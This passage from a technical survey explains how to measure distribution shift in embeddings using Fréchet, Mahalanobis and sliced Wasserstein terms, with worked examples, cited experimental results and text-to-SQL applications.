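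### Shapes that two moments miss

The Fréchet term depends only on means and covariances, the first two moments of a distribution. Wu reports a 1990 result by Gelbrich that makes the consequence precise. For any two distributions with finite variances, the formula gives a lower bound on the true squared 2-Wasserstein distance, so

$$F_{\text{diag}}\;\le\;F\;\le\;W_2^2.$$

The Fréchet term is therefore a lower bound on the squared distance between the two clouds, so a small value doesn't show that they are close. In the earlier example of two lumps against a central lump, the Fréchet term is 0 although the true squared distance is about 0.59.

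Chen proves that every distribution with finite, nonzero variance has the same mean and covariance as some other distribution, so a score built from those two moments alone can't tell them apart. To show how badly such a score can fail, Chen adjusted 512 small images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs.

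The comparison is a little unfair to FID. With only 512 images in 2,048 dimensions, most or all of the 58.6 is sampling noise, which the noise images avoided because the optimisation fitted them directly to the reference set's moments. A second experiment avoids this problem. Chen built a two-lump distribution with the same mean and covariance as real image features from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With 2,000 points per sample, its FID from the real features was 24.5, against 24.3 for a second real sample. Using 25,000 points reduced the sampling noise, but the two values were still almost equal, at 2.00 and 1.99.

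These cases are constructed deliberately. A new customer's questions are unlikely to match the old mean and covariance in thousands of dimensions by accident, so a natural shift will probably increase the Fréchet term at least slightly. But the increase may be much smaller than the shift, and can be too small to detect above the baseline.

The sliced Wasserstein term is included to remedy this, because it responds to shape. Chen proposes another such measure, ZID, which calculates in three ways how similar points are to others in their own sample, then compares the results with those obtained after shuffling the source and target labels. ZID detected each of eight kinds of change at least 70% of the time. Each of the 12 existing methods in the comparison had at least one kind of change that it detected no more than 8% of the time.

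### Directions with large variance

As with any Euclidean distance, the directions with the largest variance tend to dominate the Fréchet term, and the term's size depends on the units of the embeddings.

An adversarial network can exploit this dependence on units. *AdvFD* (2026) describes a method for training image generators with such a network, whose features are supposed to expose differences between real and generated images. With the raw Fréchet distance, the network can increase the distance without limit by scaling up its features, even though this exposes no new differences.

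The remedy is again to divide by the source's spread. Schneider and colleagues did this because they averaged the distance over many layers, and layers with large values would otherwise have dominated the average. With diagonal covariance matrices, their version is

$$\tilde F(S,T)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left[\frac{(\mu_{T,i}-\mu_{S,i})^2}{\sigma_{S,i}^2}+\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{T,i}}{\sigma_{S,i}}\right)^2\right].$$

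In the worked example, moving the mean by 1 now gives 0.25 along the wide axis and 1 along the narrow one, and halving the spread gives 0.5. *AdvFD* instead uses the full covariance matrix and whitens both samples with the statistics of the real images, so the distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, not just a change of units.

One drawback of normalising is that the distance is no longer symmetric between source and target. Another is that it gives great weight to directions in which the source hardly varies. If the source variance along a direction is 0.0001, a shift of 0.1 adds 100 to the normalised distance but only 0.01 to the raw one. A ridge limits this effect but makes the invariance approximate. The mean part of the normalised distance is also the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means, so the raw Fréchet term may add more information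 to a descriptor that already has a Mahalanobis term.

### Growth and shrinkage look alike

The Fréchet term has no sign, so a target that is more spread out than the source can score the same as one that is narrower. Swapping the source and target also leaves the term unchanged. In the worked example, halving both standard deviations gives 1.25, and so does increasing both by half. The narrower target could be a customer who keeps asking the same few questions, and the wider one a much more varied workload.

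Chen tested this by taking two separate sets of 2,500 real images and multiplying the spread of one by a factor $c$. FID was nearly equal at $c=0.8$ and $c=1.1$. It was slightly lower at $c=0.9$ (19.43) than at $c=1$ (19.50), so a mild loss of variety looked like an improvement.

The formula explains both results. Let $V$ be the total variance of each sample and $b$ the no-shift baseline. Ignoring the small difference in means, scaling the target's spread by $c$ gives

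$$V(1-c)^2+b\,c.$$

Shrinking the target also shrinks its sampling noise, so the second part falls as $c$ falls and the minimum lies slightly below $c=1$. Chen's two values imply that $V$ is about 188. The formula then gives 23.1 at $c=0.8$ and 23.3 at $c=1.1$.

The effect can be much larger when the baseline is large compared with the total variance. Chen compared mild with severe losses of variety, using 200 images per sample and 128 dimensions, and FID was higher for the severe loss in only 27 of 100 pairs, fewer than the 50 expected by chance.

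The simplest fix is to report the ratio of total variances, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_S)$, next to the Fréchet term. The ratio is 0.25 when the standard deviations halve and 2.25 when they grow by half. ZID includes a signed measure of spread for the same purpose.

### The same change against different reference sets

A change in the target can raise the Fréchet term against one source sample and lower it against another. Lee and Pak (May 2026) studied this in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes an image by removing noise in steps. Images made with more steps generally score higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Lee and Pak varied the number of steps from 15 to 50 and computed FID against six sets of real images, generating one image for each real one.

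With two sets of face photographs, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, FID fell as the images improved, but it rose with COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, which contain all kinds of scenes and objects. The result with MJHQ-30K was in between.

Lee and Pak then asked which properties of the reference set predict the slope. They measured density, as the average negative log distance from each image to its 80th-nearest neighbour, and effective rank, an entropy-based version of effective dimension. Density explained 70.7% of the variation in slopes between datasets, and effective rank explained 66.1%. FID tended to improve with more steps when the reference set was dense and filled fewer dimensions, as with the face sets.

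They also compared FID with precision (how realistic the generated images are) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover). With CelebA-HQ as the reference set, FID mostly tracked precision, which alone accounted for 95% of the variation in FID, while recall accounted for almost none. With Flickr30K, FID mostly tracked recall, which accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 31% for precision.

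The pattern also held with DINOv2 features, where density and effective rank explained 83% and 84% of the variation in slopes. It held again when Lee and Pak replaced the Fréchet distance with a kernel-based one, so switching to another distance may not help. But six datasets are very few for this kind of analysis, and the face sets have both the highest density and the lowest effective rank, so the study can't separate the two properties.

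For generators, Lee and Pak recommend using a concentrated reference set or reporting both properties alongside FID. A team that measures shift usually can't choose its reference set, because that set is the training data. It can still report the two properties, and it shouldn't compare raw Fréchet terms between models with different training sets.

### Splitting the distance by direction

Lee and Kim offer a way to see which directions a Fréchet distance comes from. The cheapest matching between the two Gaussians moves each source point $x$ to

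$$x'=\mu_T+A(x-\mu_S),\qquad A=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\Sigma_T\Sigma_S^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}.$$

The directional Fréchet distance along a unit vector $w$ is the average squared movement in that direction:

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x-x')\right)^2\right]=\left(w^\top(\mu_S-\mu_T)\right)^2+w^\top(I-A)\,\Sigma_S\,(I-A)\,w.$$

The Fréchet term is the sum of a part from the means and a part from the covariances. By Pythagoras' theorem, the contributions along any $D$ perpendicular directions add up to the full term. The eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[(x-x')(x-x')^\top]$ are the most useful set of directions, because no single direction accounts for more of the distance than the first eigenvector.

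In the example with correlation 0.8, the direction along the ellipse contributes 0.117 and the direction across it 0.306, which add up to 0.422. Each original axis contributes 0.211, even though the two clouds have identical projections onto it, because points have to move along both axes to turn a round cloud into a tilted ellipse. The diagonal variant can't exceed the full term because it uses the matching with the smallest mean squared displacement for each axis separately, and no single matching of the whole clouds can achieve a smaller one on any axis.

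Lee and Kim applied the method to the puzzle about denoising steps. They compared COCO with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had made in 50 steps, for which FID was 14.6. One of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of this distance. To interpret this direction, they compared it with 24 photographic concepts using CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. The direction ran roughly from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were 0.69 standard deviations closer to the simple end. Along the second direction, the means were the same, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the COCO images. Lee and Kim interpreted this mainly as a narrower range of lighting and of indoor and outdoor scenes.

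As the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, the first direction accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID. The extra steps improved the images but also made them simpler, and so less like COCO's cluttered scenes. Simplicity describes this direction only approximately, since a direction built from the simplicity concept alone accounted for 10.9% of FID, less than half the first direction's share.

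The same analysis helps explain why the choice of reference set matters. Extra steps moved the mean of the generated images in similar directions for all six sets (cosine similarities ranged from 0.52 to 0.88). Along the leading direction, the mean moved away from COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet and towards the two face sets. A reference set's position relative to this movement may therefore matter more than its density or effective rank.

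The split also quantifies the earlier comparison of video encoders. For clips that flickered with motion blur, the ten leading appearance directions accounted for 66% of the distance in I3D features, and the ten leading flicker directions accounted for 27%. In VideoMAE-v2 features, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap, so some of the distance can be counted in both shares.

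The protein results show how easy it is to misread a single total. A direction that Lee and Kim associate with overly regular structures accounted for 66% of the distance between generated and real proteins. The direction that separates beta sheets from helices, the two common ways a protein chain folds, accounted for only 5.5%. The paper that introduced the protein score had partly attributed the gap to missing beta sheets, which was plausible because 58% of the generated structures that Lee and Kim examined had none.

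A text-to-SQL team could use the method without a list of concepts by sorting source and target questions along the leading direction and reading the ones at each end. The team would need full covariance matrices and enough target questions to estimate them, since with few points the leading directions may partly reflect noise. The diagonal variant is also a sum, with one contribution per coordinate, but a single embedding coordinate seldom has a clear meaning.

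## Computing the Mahalanobis term

The calculation of the Mahalanobis term first gives every target embedding a distance from the source mean, then summarises the distances in one or two numbers for the whole sample. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $x$ is

$$d^2(x)=(x-\mu_S)^\top\,\Sigma_S^{-1}\,(x-\mu_S).$$

Whitening makes the formula easier to read. The vector $z=\Sigma_S^{-1/2}(x-\mu_S)$ is the same point after a change of coordinates that gives the source mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary length of $z$. Along the source's principal axes, it is also a sum:

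$$d^2(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $l_i$ is how far $x$ lies from the mean along axis $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the source's variance there. Two units along an axis with variance 4 add 1 to the sum, and two units along an axis with variance 0.01 add 400.

If the source is Gaussian, a larger distance means a lower density of source points. The log of the fitted density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac12\,d^2(x)-\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi\Sigma_S),$$

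and only the first part depends on $x$. Moving from distance 2 to distance 3 lowers the density by a factor of about 12. This is why a large distance suggests that the model saw few similar examples in training. If the source isn't Gaussian, the distance still ranks points by the density of the fitted Gaussian, which may be high in places where the real source has no points.

A program can compute the Mahalanobis distance without inverting $\Sigma_S$. It factors the matrix once as $LL^\top$, with $L$ lower triangular, then solves $Lz=x-\mu_S$ for each target point $x$ and takes the length of $z$. It can reuse $L$ for every later target sample.

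### The diagonal version in FusionSQL

Pham and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the source, so the distance of target point $y_j$ is

$$r_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(y_{j,i}-\mu_{S,i})^2}{\sigma_{S,i}^2}}.$$

This step, which they call whitening, whitens the source only if the coordinates are uncorrelated. Otherwise $r_j$ is a standardised Euclidean distance, the diagonal variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

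Suppose a source has two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The features tend to rise and fall together, so points near (1, 1) are more common than points near (1, −1). The squared Mahalanobis distances of these two points are 1.1 and 10, and the fitted density is about 85 times higher at (1, 1). FusionSQL's version, the standardised Euclidean distance, ignores the correlation and gives both points a squared distance of 2. A target question that combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way may therefore get no larger a distance than an ordinary question.

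The diagonal version of the Mahalanobis term is fast and stable. It needs no matrix factorisation, and it works when the source has fewer points than dimensions, as long as no coordinate is constant.

### From many distances to one number

The average squared distance of the target points has a closed form:

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}d^2(y_j)=\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma_T\right)+(\mu_T-\mu_S)^\top\Sigma_S^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_S).$$

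The first part compares the spreads, and the second is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means. For the source itself, the first part equals $D$ and the second is zero.

In the two-dimensional example from the Fréchet section, the source has variances 4 and 1 and no correlation. Its own average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2. Moving the target's mean by 1 along the wide axis adds 1/4 and gives 2.25. Moving it by 1 along the narrow axis adds 1 and gives 3. The Fréchet term was 1 in both cases.

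If the mean stays the same and both standard deviations halve, the average falls to 0.5. Target points are now closer to the source mean, on average, than source points are. A reader who assumes that a larger Mahalanobis term always means more shift, and a smaller one less, will miss this change.

Something similar happens with real benchmarks, where moving from varied to simple questions can lower the term. Pham and colleagues report the means and variances of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's embeddings, reduced to four dimensions, for BIRD, which has realistic business and research queries, and WikiSQL, which has questions about single tables. WikiSQL's variances are much smaller. With BIRD as the source, the formula gives WikiSQL an average squared standardised distance of 0.75, compared with 4 for BIRD itself. With WikiSQL as the source, BIRD's average is about 28, so the term is far from symmetric.

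The paper lists a Mahalanobis value of 2.40 for the move from BIRD to WikiSQL. An average squared distance of 0.75 means the average distance can be at most 0.87, so the 2.40 must come from a different calculation or scaling. The printed values are therefore not suitable reference points for teams computing their own.

The average squared distance depends only on means and covariances, like the Fréchet term, so it can't detect a change of shape that preserves both. The mean and standard deviation of the distances $r_j$, which FusionSQL reports, can detect such a change. In the earlier example of two lumps against a central lump, every source point is 1 standard deviation from the mean, while the target points are at distances 1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The average squared distance is 1 for both, but the average distance drops from 1 for the source to 0.71 for the target, and the standard deviation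 of the distances rises from 0 to 0.71.

The tail share is the fraction of target points whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 99th percentile of held-out source distances. Without a shift, it should be about 1%. It does not measure changes in the middle of the distribution. An upper quantile, such as the target's own 99th percentile, measures how far out the tail reaches.

The summaries differ most when a few points move a long way. For example, the source could be a one-dimensional standard normal, and the target could have 98% of its points from the same distribution and 2% lying 10 standard deviations from the source mean. The third row below shows a target with the same average distance as this one, but whose standard deviation is 23% larger than the source's and which has no separate group of distant points.

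| Target | Average distance | Standard deviation of distances | Share beyond the source's 99th percentile | Target's 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.0% | 2.6 |
| 2% of points 10 standard deviations away | 0.98 | 1.42 | 3.0% | 10 |
| Spread 23% wider | 0.98 | 0.74 | 3.6% | 3.2 |

The average rises only from 0.80 to 0.98, because the outliers are just 2% of the points. The tail share triples, but it is even higher for the mild widening because it doesn't measure how far out the points are. The standard deviation and the 99th percentile separate the two cases clearly, but the 99th percentile fails if the outliers are rarer. With 0.5% of points 10 standard deviations away, it rises only from 2.6 to 2.8.

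FusionSQL's pair of numbers works reasonably well here, since the standard deviation more than doubles. The tail share is easier for someone reading a report to interpret, and the obvious next step is to look at the questions beyond the threshold.

### What distances look like in 8,192 dimensions

Almost no points of an 8,192-dimensional Gaussian lie near the mean, unlike in one dimension, where most do. A point's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is a sum of 8,192 independent squared values, each averaging 1, so it has mean 8,192 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\times 8192}=128$. The distance clusters near 90.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and 99% of source points lie between roughly 88.7 and 92.3 from the mean.

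The density is highest at the mean, but the volume at a given distance from the mean grows so quickly with distance that nearly all the points lie in a thin shell. A target point at distance 45 has a much higher fitted density than any source point, yet it is as atypical of the source as one at distance 136.

The tail share should therefore count unusually small distances as well as large ones. If the target's spread is 1% narrower than the source's in every direction, the average distance falls to about 89.6. Around 15% of target points then lie below the source's 1st percentile and almost none lie above its 99th, so a tail share that counted only large distances would fall nearly to zero.

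The shell also makes large movements along a single axis hard to detect. Displacing a point by 10 standard deviations along one axis raises its expected squared distance from 8,192 to 8,292, and the distance by only 0.55. About 6% of such points exceed the 99th percentile of source distances. In the dilution example, the 2% of displaced points raised the tail share from 1% to 3%, but in 8,192 dimensions they would raise it only to 1.1%.

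Real embeddings probably form a thicker shell, especially under the diagonal version, because their coordinates are correlated. If the correlations reduce the effective dimension to 100, the standardised distance still centres near 90, but its standard deviation is about 6.4 instead of 0.7. Heavy tails thicken the shell further. A team should therefore estimate the expected range from held-out source points rather than the Gaussian formula.

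### One Gaussian over several clusters

Training data often forms clusters, which a single Gaussian describes badly. Suppose half the source points centre on −3 and half on 3, with variance 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the variance is 10. A target point at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the smallest possible, even though the source is about 45 times denser at the centre of either cluster.

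The usual repair gives each class its own mean $\mu_k$ and all classes a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, the average covariance within classes. The distance to the nearest class is then

$$d_{\text{class}}^2(x)=\min_k\,(x-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(x-\mu_k).$$

The point at 0 now has a distance of 3.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made this version widely known by using it to flag individual images unlike a classifier's training data. Lee and colleagues argued that the output layer of a standard classifier is mathematically equivalent to a model with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix, so the features might follow such Gaussians.

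Their main results relied heavily on making a small change to each input before scoring it and on combining the distances from several layers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, the distance alone detected 54.5% of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Adding both steps raised this to 96.4%, compared with 86.6% for ODIN, the leading earlier method.

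Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the Gaussian explanation and tested the distance without class means. On the same pair of datasets, a single Gaussian scored an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as the version with class means. With the additions, the two versions were within 0.6 points of each other on six further pairs. The gap was larger on kinds of foreign data not used in tuning, where class means helped models trained on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.4 points and slightly hurt models trained on CIFAR-100.

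So the clusters matter less than the one-dimensional example suggests, at least for target data that is very different from the source. In many dimensions, a target point that falls between clusters will usually also differ from the source along some other axis.

Text-to-SQL data has no classes in this sense. A team could group the training questions by database or subject, or cluster them with an algorithm such as k-means. Each group needs enough points for a stable mean, and the team would also need to record the number of groups.

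### Near shifts and the relative distance

Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested which principal components matter for classification and which matter for detecting foreign images. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the first 9 of 512 components explained about 70% of the variance and were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. Those 503 components, which the classifier hardly used, were more useful for detecting SVHN images. The Mahalanobis distance over them scored 94.05%, slightly above the full distance, compared with 88.09% over the first 9.

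Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the opposite with a subtler shift. They used CIFAR-100 as the source and took the foreign images from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs of different objects. The two sets differed along the 120 axes with the largest variance and looked alike along the rest. Every axis contributes about 1 to the squared distance of an ordinary point, so the many axes without a difference obscured the difference along the other 120, and the AUROC was only 75%.

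The two results are consistent if inputs very unlike the source data activate features that the source data barely activates, while inputs similar to the source data differ from it mainly in the features that separate its classes. A new customer's questions may be closer to the second case, since they are written in ordinary English, though about a new database.

Ren and colleagues subtract the part that all the classes share:

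$$d_{\text{rel}}^2(x)=d_{\text{class}}^2(x)-d_0^2(x),$$

where $d_0$ is the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to the whole source. Along an axis where the class means coincide, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. Up to a constant, the result is a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the nearest class explains the point with how well the source as a whole does. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose to 81%. In a simulation in which the foreign data differed along only one axis, it rose from 83% to 100%.

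The gain was larger for text. CLINC is a collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, including some that the assistant doesn't support. With embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning, the relative distance detected unsupported requests with an AUROC of 92.0%, compared with 75.5% for the plain distance. After fine-tuning on the task, the plain distance scored 97.9% and the relative one 97.6%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the features that don't help to separate classes. On genomic sequences, however, the relative distance did better even after fine-tuning, scoring 72.0% compared with 55.9% for the plain one.

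Subtracting a background distance doesn't work when a single Gaussian is fitted to the source, because the two distances are then the same and their difference is always zero. The correction requires either groups in the source or a second, broader reference sample as the background.

Averaging over a whole target sample also makes near shifts easier to detect. If 1,000 target points all move by 10 standard deviations along one axis of an 8,192-dimensional Gaussian source, their average squared distance rises by 100. Without a shift, that average would vary by only about 4 from sample to sample, so the shift is obvious in the average even though it is hard to see in any single point.

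A shift of 1 standard deviation is still undetectable in the average squared distance, which it raises by only 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the two means is much more sensitive. If the source's mean and covariance were known exactly, it would be about 8.2 without a shift and vary by about 0.13, so a rise of 1 would be easy to detect. Reporting it separately takes almost no extra computation, because it is already one of the two parts of the average squared distance.

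### The length of the vectors

The Mahalanobis distance also depends on the length of the embedding vector, which may have little to do with whether an input is familiar. If embeddings were Gaussian, those from one class would all have nearly the same length in high dimensions. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) checked this on SwinV2-B, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and found that lengths varied far more, within and between classes, than they would under the fitted Gaussians.

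Short vectors got small distances whether or not the images came from the source data. Plain black or single-coloured images tend to produce weak activations and so short vectors, and the method often classified them as ordinary. SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 tests with such simple synthetic images.

The repair first divides each vector by its length, so that all points lie on a sphere, then computes the means, covariance matrix and distances as usual. With this change, SwinV2-B passed all 17 tests. Müller and Hein measured the false-positive rate, the share of foreign images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. The average rate over 44 ImageNet models and five sets of foreign images fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models didn't improve, two of which came from a training recipe that already produced vectors of similar length.

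Normalising the vectors hides any shift that affects only their lengths. If the target's vectors were the source's vectors doubled, the distance would show no shift. With mean pooling, vector length can depend on the number of tokens in a question, which may be a nuisance or a change the team wants to know about. Reporting the ratio of average lengths alongside the normalised distance keeps this information.

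Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, vary the degree of normalisation by replacing each vector $z$ with $z/\|z\|^{\beta}$, so $\beta=0$ changes nothing and $\beta=1$ puts every vector on the unit sphere. The best $\beta$ varied widely between models and datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They choose $\beta$ from the source data alone, using its local intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which neighbouring points spread out) and how steeply the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest. The gain over full normalisation was small. Across 21 models, the average false-positive rate was 37.2% with the chosen $\beta$, 37.6% with $\beta=1$ and 40.4% with no normalisation.

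### Stabilising the inverse covariance

Inverting the covariance turns small variances into large weights, so a small error in a small variance becomes a large error in the distance. If the true variance along an axis is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0001, that axis gets ten times the weight it should. With $D$ or fewer source points, some estimated variances are zero, so the inverse doesn't exist. Even with more points, new data from the same distribution comes out further away than the data used for the fit.

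Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_S+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_S)}{D}\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This leaves the total variance unchanged but makes the variances along the principal axes more equal, and for any $\alpha$ above 0 the inverse exists.

Even a little shrinkage can change the distance a great deal. For example, if a source has variances 4 and 0.01, a target point 0.5 from the mean along the narrow axis has a squared distance of 25 without shrinkage, 8.3 with $\alpha=0.01$ and 1.2 with $\alpha=0.1$. Shrinkage reduces the weight of low-variance axes, where Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of the signal for images very unlike the training data. More shrinkage therefore protects against noise but makes such shifts harder to detect.

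Shrinking $\Sigma_S$ towards its diagonal instead keeps each coordinate's variance and weakens only the correlations. At $\alpha=1$, the Mahalanobis distance becomes FusionSQL's standardised Euclidean distance. With either kind of shrinkage, the source's average squared distance may no longer equal $D$, so the new reference value has to be estimated from held-out source points.

Another fix, from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), is to adjust the covariance matrix dynamically. On four near-shift tests with a small image classifier, this raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%.

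### Which version to use

No version of the Mahalanobis distance is best for every model. Janiak and colleagues compared several on image models, using ImageNet as the source data and five out-of-distribution image sets. The table gives average false-positive rates in percent (lower is better) for three versions, all of which use class means.

| Model | Plain | Normalised | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
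| ViT-L, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 25.3 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 33.8 | 34.5 | 41.4 |
| EVA02, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 56.5 | 50.6 | 36.7 |
| Average of 21 models | 40.4 | 37.6 | 38.3 |

The choice of model matters more than the version of the distance. Results with the plain distance range from 25.3% to 56.5% across models, while the averages of the three versions differ by less than 3 points. The relative distance greatly improved EVA02's results and made DINOv2's clearly worse. It mostly helped models that hadn't been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which agrees with Ren and colleagues, but DINOv2 is an exception. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would do well.

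*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares the plain and normalised Mahalanobis distances with 20 other kinds of detector. For models trained on smaller image datasets, such as CIFAR-10, the normalised distance beat the plain one in 93% of comparisons for VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% for a vision transformer. However, it rarely reached the group of statistically indistinguishable best detectors. On ImageNet, the normalised distance was the single best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other, compared with 6% for the plain distance.

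Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried projecting the features onto their leading principal components before computing the distance. On convolutional networks, this improved on the plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. The projection removes the low-variance axes that helped Kamoi and Kobayashi's detector, so whether those axes hold signal or noise evidently depends on the model and the shift. Computing separate distances over the high-variance and low-variance axes avoids having to guess whether the low-variance ones are useful.

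These comparisons all score single images, and most of them use class labels. A dataset-level term averages over hundreds or thousands of points, which removes much of the noise that separates good detectors from bad ones, so the rankings may not carry over to text-to-SQL workloads. A team without classes could reasonably start with a single Gaussian with light shrinkage. The team should report the average distance, the standard deviation, and the shares of target points below the source's 1st percentile and above its 99th. It should also repeat the calculation with normalised vectors and, if the two sets of results disagree, check vector length first.

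## Computing the sliced Wasserstein term

The sliced Wasserstein term compares the source and target samples along one direction at a time and averages the results. On a line, sorting gives the exact Wasserstein distance, so the calculation needs neither a fitted Gaussian nor an inverse covariance matrix. If $\theta$ is a vector of length 1, projecting an embedding $x$ onto it gives the single number $\theta^\top x$, the embedding's position along that direction. The term is the average, over all directions, of the squared distance between the two projected samples:

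$$\mathrm{SW}(S,T)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[W_2^2\left(\theta^\top S,\ \theta^\top T\right)\right].$$

This average is zero only if the two distributions are identical, whereas the Fréchet term is zero whenever their means and covariances are equal. The average has no general formula, so programs estimate it from $L$ random slices.

### The steps and their cost

1. Draw $D$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a uniformly random direction. Repeat until there are $L$ slices.
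2. Project every source and target embedding onto every slice, which takes one matrix multiplication per sample.
3. For each slice, sort the projected source values and the projected target values.
4. Match the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next and so on, and average the squared differences.
5. Average the results over the $L$ slices.

Step 4 needs a small change when $n$ and $m$ differ. Let $Q_S(t)$ be the value below which a fraction $t$ of the projected source points lie, and $Q_T(t)$ the same for the target. The squared distance along the slice is then

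$$W_2^2=\int_0^1\left(Q_S(t)-Q_T(t)\right)^2dt.$$

If the source values are 0, 1 and 2 and the target values are 0 and 3, $Q_S$ jumps at $t=1/3$ and $t=2/3$, and $Q_T$ jumps at $t=1/2$. Both functions are constant between jumps, so the integral has four pieces: $0\cdot\tfrac13+1\cdot\tfrac16+4\cdot\tfrac16+1\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac76$. Evaluating both functions at, say, 1,000 evenly spaced values of $t$ is simpler but may skip the most extreme points. Discarding points from the larger sample to match the sizes wastes data.

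Pham and colleagues give the cost as proportional to

$$L\,D\,(n+m)+L\,(n+m)\log(n+m),$$

where the first part is for projecting and the second for sorting. With 10,000 source points, 500 target points, 8,192 dimensions and 64 slices, projecting takes about 5.5 billion multiplications and sorting about 9 million comparisons, so sorting hardly matters. Forming the two full covariance matrices for the Fréchet term would take at least 64 times as many multiplications as projecting. A team that keeps the same slices for every target can also project and sort the source once and store the result.

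### A moved mean, two lumps and a tilt

Suppose the target is the source moved by a vector $v$. Along a slice, every projected point moves by $\theta^\top v$, so the squared distance is $(\theta^\top v)^2$. If one axis lies along $v$, this is $\|v\|^2$ times the squared coordinate of $\theta$ on that axis. The $D$ squared coordinates of $\theta$ add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/D$, and the sliced term is $\|v\|^2/D$. For a shift of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, it is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, while the Fréchet term is 1 in any dimension.

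The mean always contributes in this way, whatever else has changed. As Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, prove,

$$\mathrm{SW}(S,T)=\mathrm{SW}(\bar S,\bar T)+\frac{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2}{D},$$

where $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ are the samples after subtracting their own means. A program can compute the mean part exactly and use slices only for the rest.

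Multiplying the term by $D$ makes values from models of different widths easier to compare. The product is still a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the full clouds, $W_2^2$. Suppose the optimal matching of the full clouds is used on every slice. A move of length $a$ has an average squared projection of $a^2/D$, so the mean squared distance between matched projections, averaged over slices, is $W_2^2/D$. Sorting each slice separately can only reduce this distance.

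Some programs average the distances without squaring them, and the description of FusionSQL suggests that it does too. For the shift of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the average unsquared distance is 0.0125 and the square root of the average squared distance is 0.0156, so it is worth checking which one a program returns.

The term's advantage over the Fréchet term appears when the mean and variance stay the same. In one dimension, let the source be a standard Gaussian and the target two equal point masses at −1 and 1. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet term is 0. Sorting sends the lower half of the Gaussian to −1 and the upper half to 1, so a source point $z$ moves by $|z|-1$ or its negative, and

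$$W_2^2=\mathbb{E}\left[(|z|-1)^2\right]=2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.40.$$

The sliced term also responds to correlations, unlike the diagonal Fréchet variant. In the earlier example of a round cloud that becomes an ellipse with correlation 0.8, the sliced term is 0.097. Multiplying by $D=2$ gives 0.19, compared with 0.42 for the full Fréchet term.

### Most random slices look Gaussian

The gain in the two-lump example can almost vanish in high dimensions. In 1984 Diaconis and Freedman showed that, under mild conditions, most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian. A random projection is a weighted sum of $D$ coordinates in which no single weight is large, and sums of many weakly related numbers tend towards a Gaussian, however each number is distributed.

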